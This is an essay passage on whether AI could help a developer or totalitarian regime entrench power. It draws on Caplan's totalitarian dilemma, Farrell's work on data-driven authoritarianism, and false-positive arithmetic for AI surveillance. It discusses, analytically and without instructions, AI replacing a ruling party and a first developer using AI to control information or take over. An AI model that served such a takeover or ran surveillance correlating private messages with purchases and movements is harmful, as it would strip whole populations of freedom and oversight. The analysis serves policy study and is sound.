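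Ignorance can cause other kinds of failure. Caplan notes that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade the Soviet Union. People in totalitarian states are afraid to pass on bad news, because warning of a disaster sounds like disloyalty. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* describes how this problem can reinforce itself. Repression makes losing power worse for the ruler, so the ruler values loyalty more and competence less when choosing advisers. Less competent advisers make bad decisions more likely.

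Aligned AI could do a lot to keep its controllers well informed. It would have no career to protect, so it could give them bad news freely, and they wouldn't have to choose between loyal advisers and competent ones. It could also look beyond what people say in public by comparing their private messages with what they buy and where they go.

Farrell, Newman and Wallace are more sceptical. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), they argue that AI could distort dictators' decisions and make the dictators themselves more dangerous. Farrell summarises part of the argument in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023): officials whose careers depend on statistics will falsify them, and an AI that learns from false statistics will give false answers. AI can be biased in any country, but people have a better chance of correcting it where they can criticise it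 openly. Where they can't, its mistakes can influence decisions that produce even worse data.

The blog post *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes an abstract that calls a related problem the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". People who expect punishment change their behaviour, so data about them are less useful, and an AI trained on those data performs worse. More surveillance may not solve this if people learn to behave at home as they do in public.

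The AI also needs a threshold for how suspicious someone must seem before it accuses them. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Lian explains that a lower threshold catches more real opponents but also more innocent people, which can provoke a backlash, while a higher one misses real threats. Suppose 1,000 of 100 million people are plotting against the developer. An AI that catches 99% of them and wrongly accuses one innocent person in 1,000 would accuse about 101,000 people, of whom 990 would be guilty.

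A superintelligence might make far fewer mistakes, and it could collect data with its own sensors instead of relying on officials who falsify statistics. But it would still lack some information that only free people produce. If nobody may study the cancer cases, an honest AI can tell its controllers that it doesn't know the cause, or it can investigate, but it can't pass on a discovery that somebody would have made if the developer had allowed the research. The developer might survive for a very long time without such discoveries if nobody else had them either.

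### A world without neighbours

This is why Caplan thinks rival states have mattered so much. Totalitarian governments try to control nearly every part of life, including what people believe. Soviet leaders limited contact with foreigners, but news that people elsewhere were richer and happier still leaked in. High officials were especially likely to see this for themselves, so many of the country's potential future leaders lost faith in its system.

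A government can keep such news out by cutting off contact, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But this also keeps out foreign ideas, so the country falls behind, and eventually its neighbours may be able to remove the government at little risk to themselves. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma. A regime needs reliable successors to survive, but it has to expose them to the outside world to keep up with its rivals.

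A world government would escape the dilemma because, like Bostrom's singleton, it would have no neighbours. Caplan thinks stopping scientific progress would even make such a government safer, because avoiding all change is easier than working out which changes are dangerous. A few totalitarian states that divided the world between them, as in George Orwell's *1984*, could also be fairly stable, because none would make the others look bad. But the more states there were, the more likely it would be that one of them would liberalise.

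Caplan doesn't expect better surveillance to solve the succession problem, because the real threat comes from secret sceptics inside the ruling party. Brain scans that exposed those sceptics, or medicine that kept a dictator alive indefinitely, would be more dangerous than better surveillance. AI that replaced the party would remove the problems of both secret sceptics and succession, if it stayed loyal. However, Caplan considers it highly implausible that the first country to make a breakthrough in something like AI could keep it to itself long enough to take over the world, because modern communications would spread it. He could be wrong about this if the takeoff were fast or the secret were well kept.

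Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives less than 1%, from what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Both are rough guesses about a totalitarian government, and a first developer wouldn't have to become one to control information. Caplan's estimate depends much more on the number of countries than on technology. With cheap genetic screening for personality, it is 3% if parents decide how to use the screening and 10% if governments regulate it heavily. It is 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall over the next thousand years, and 25% if only one country is left.
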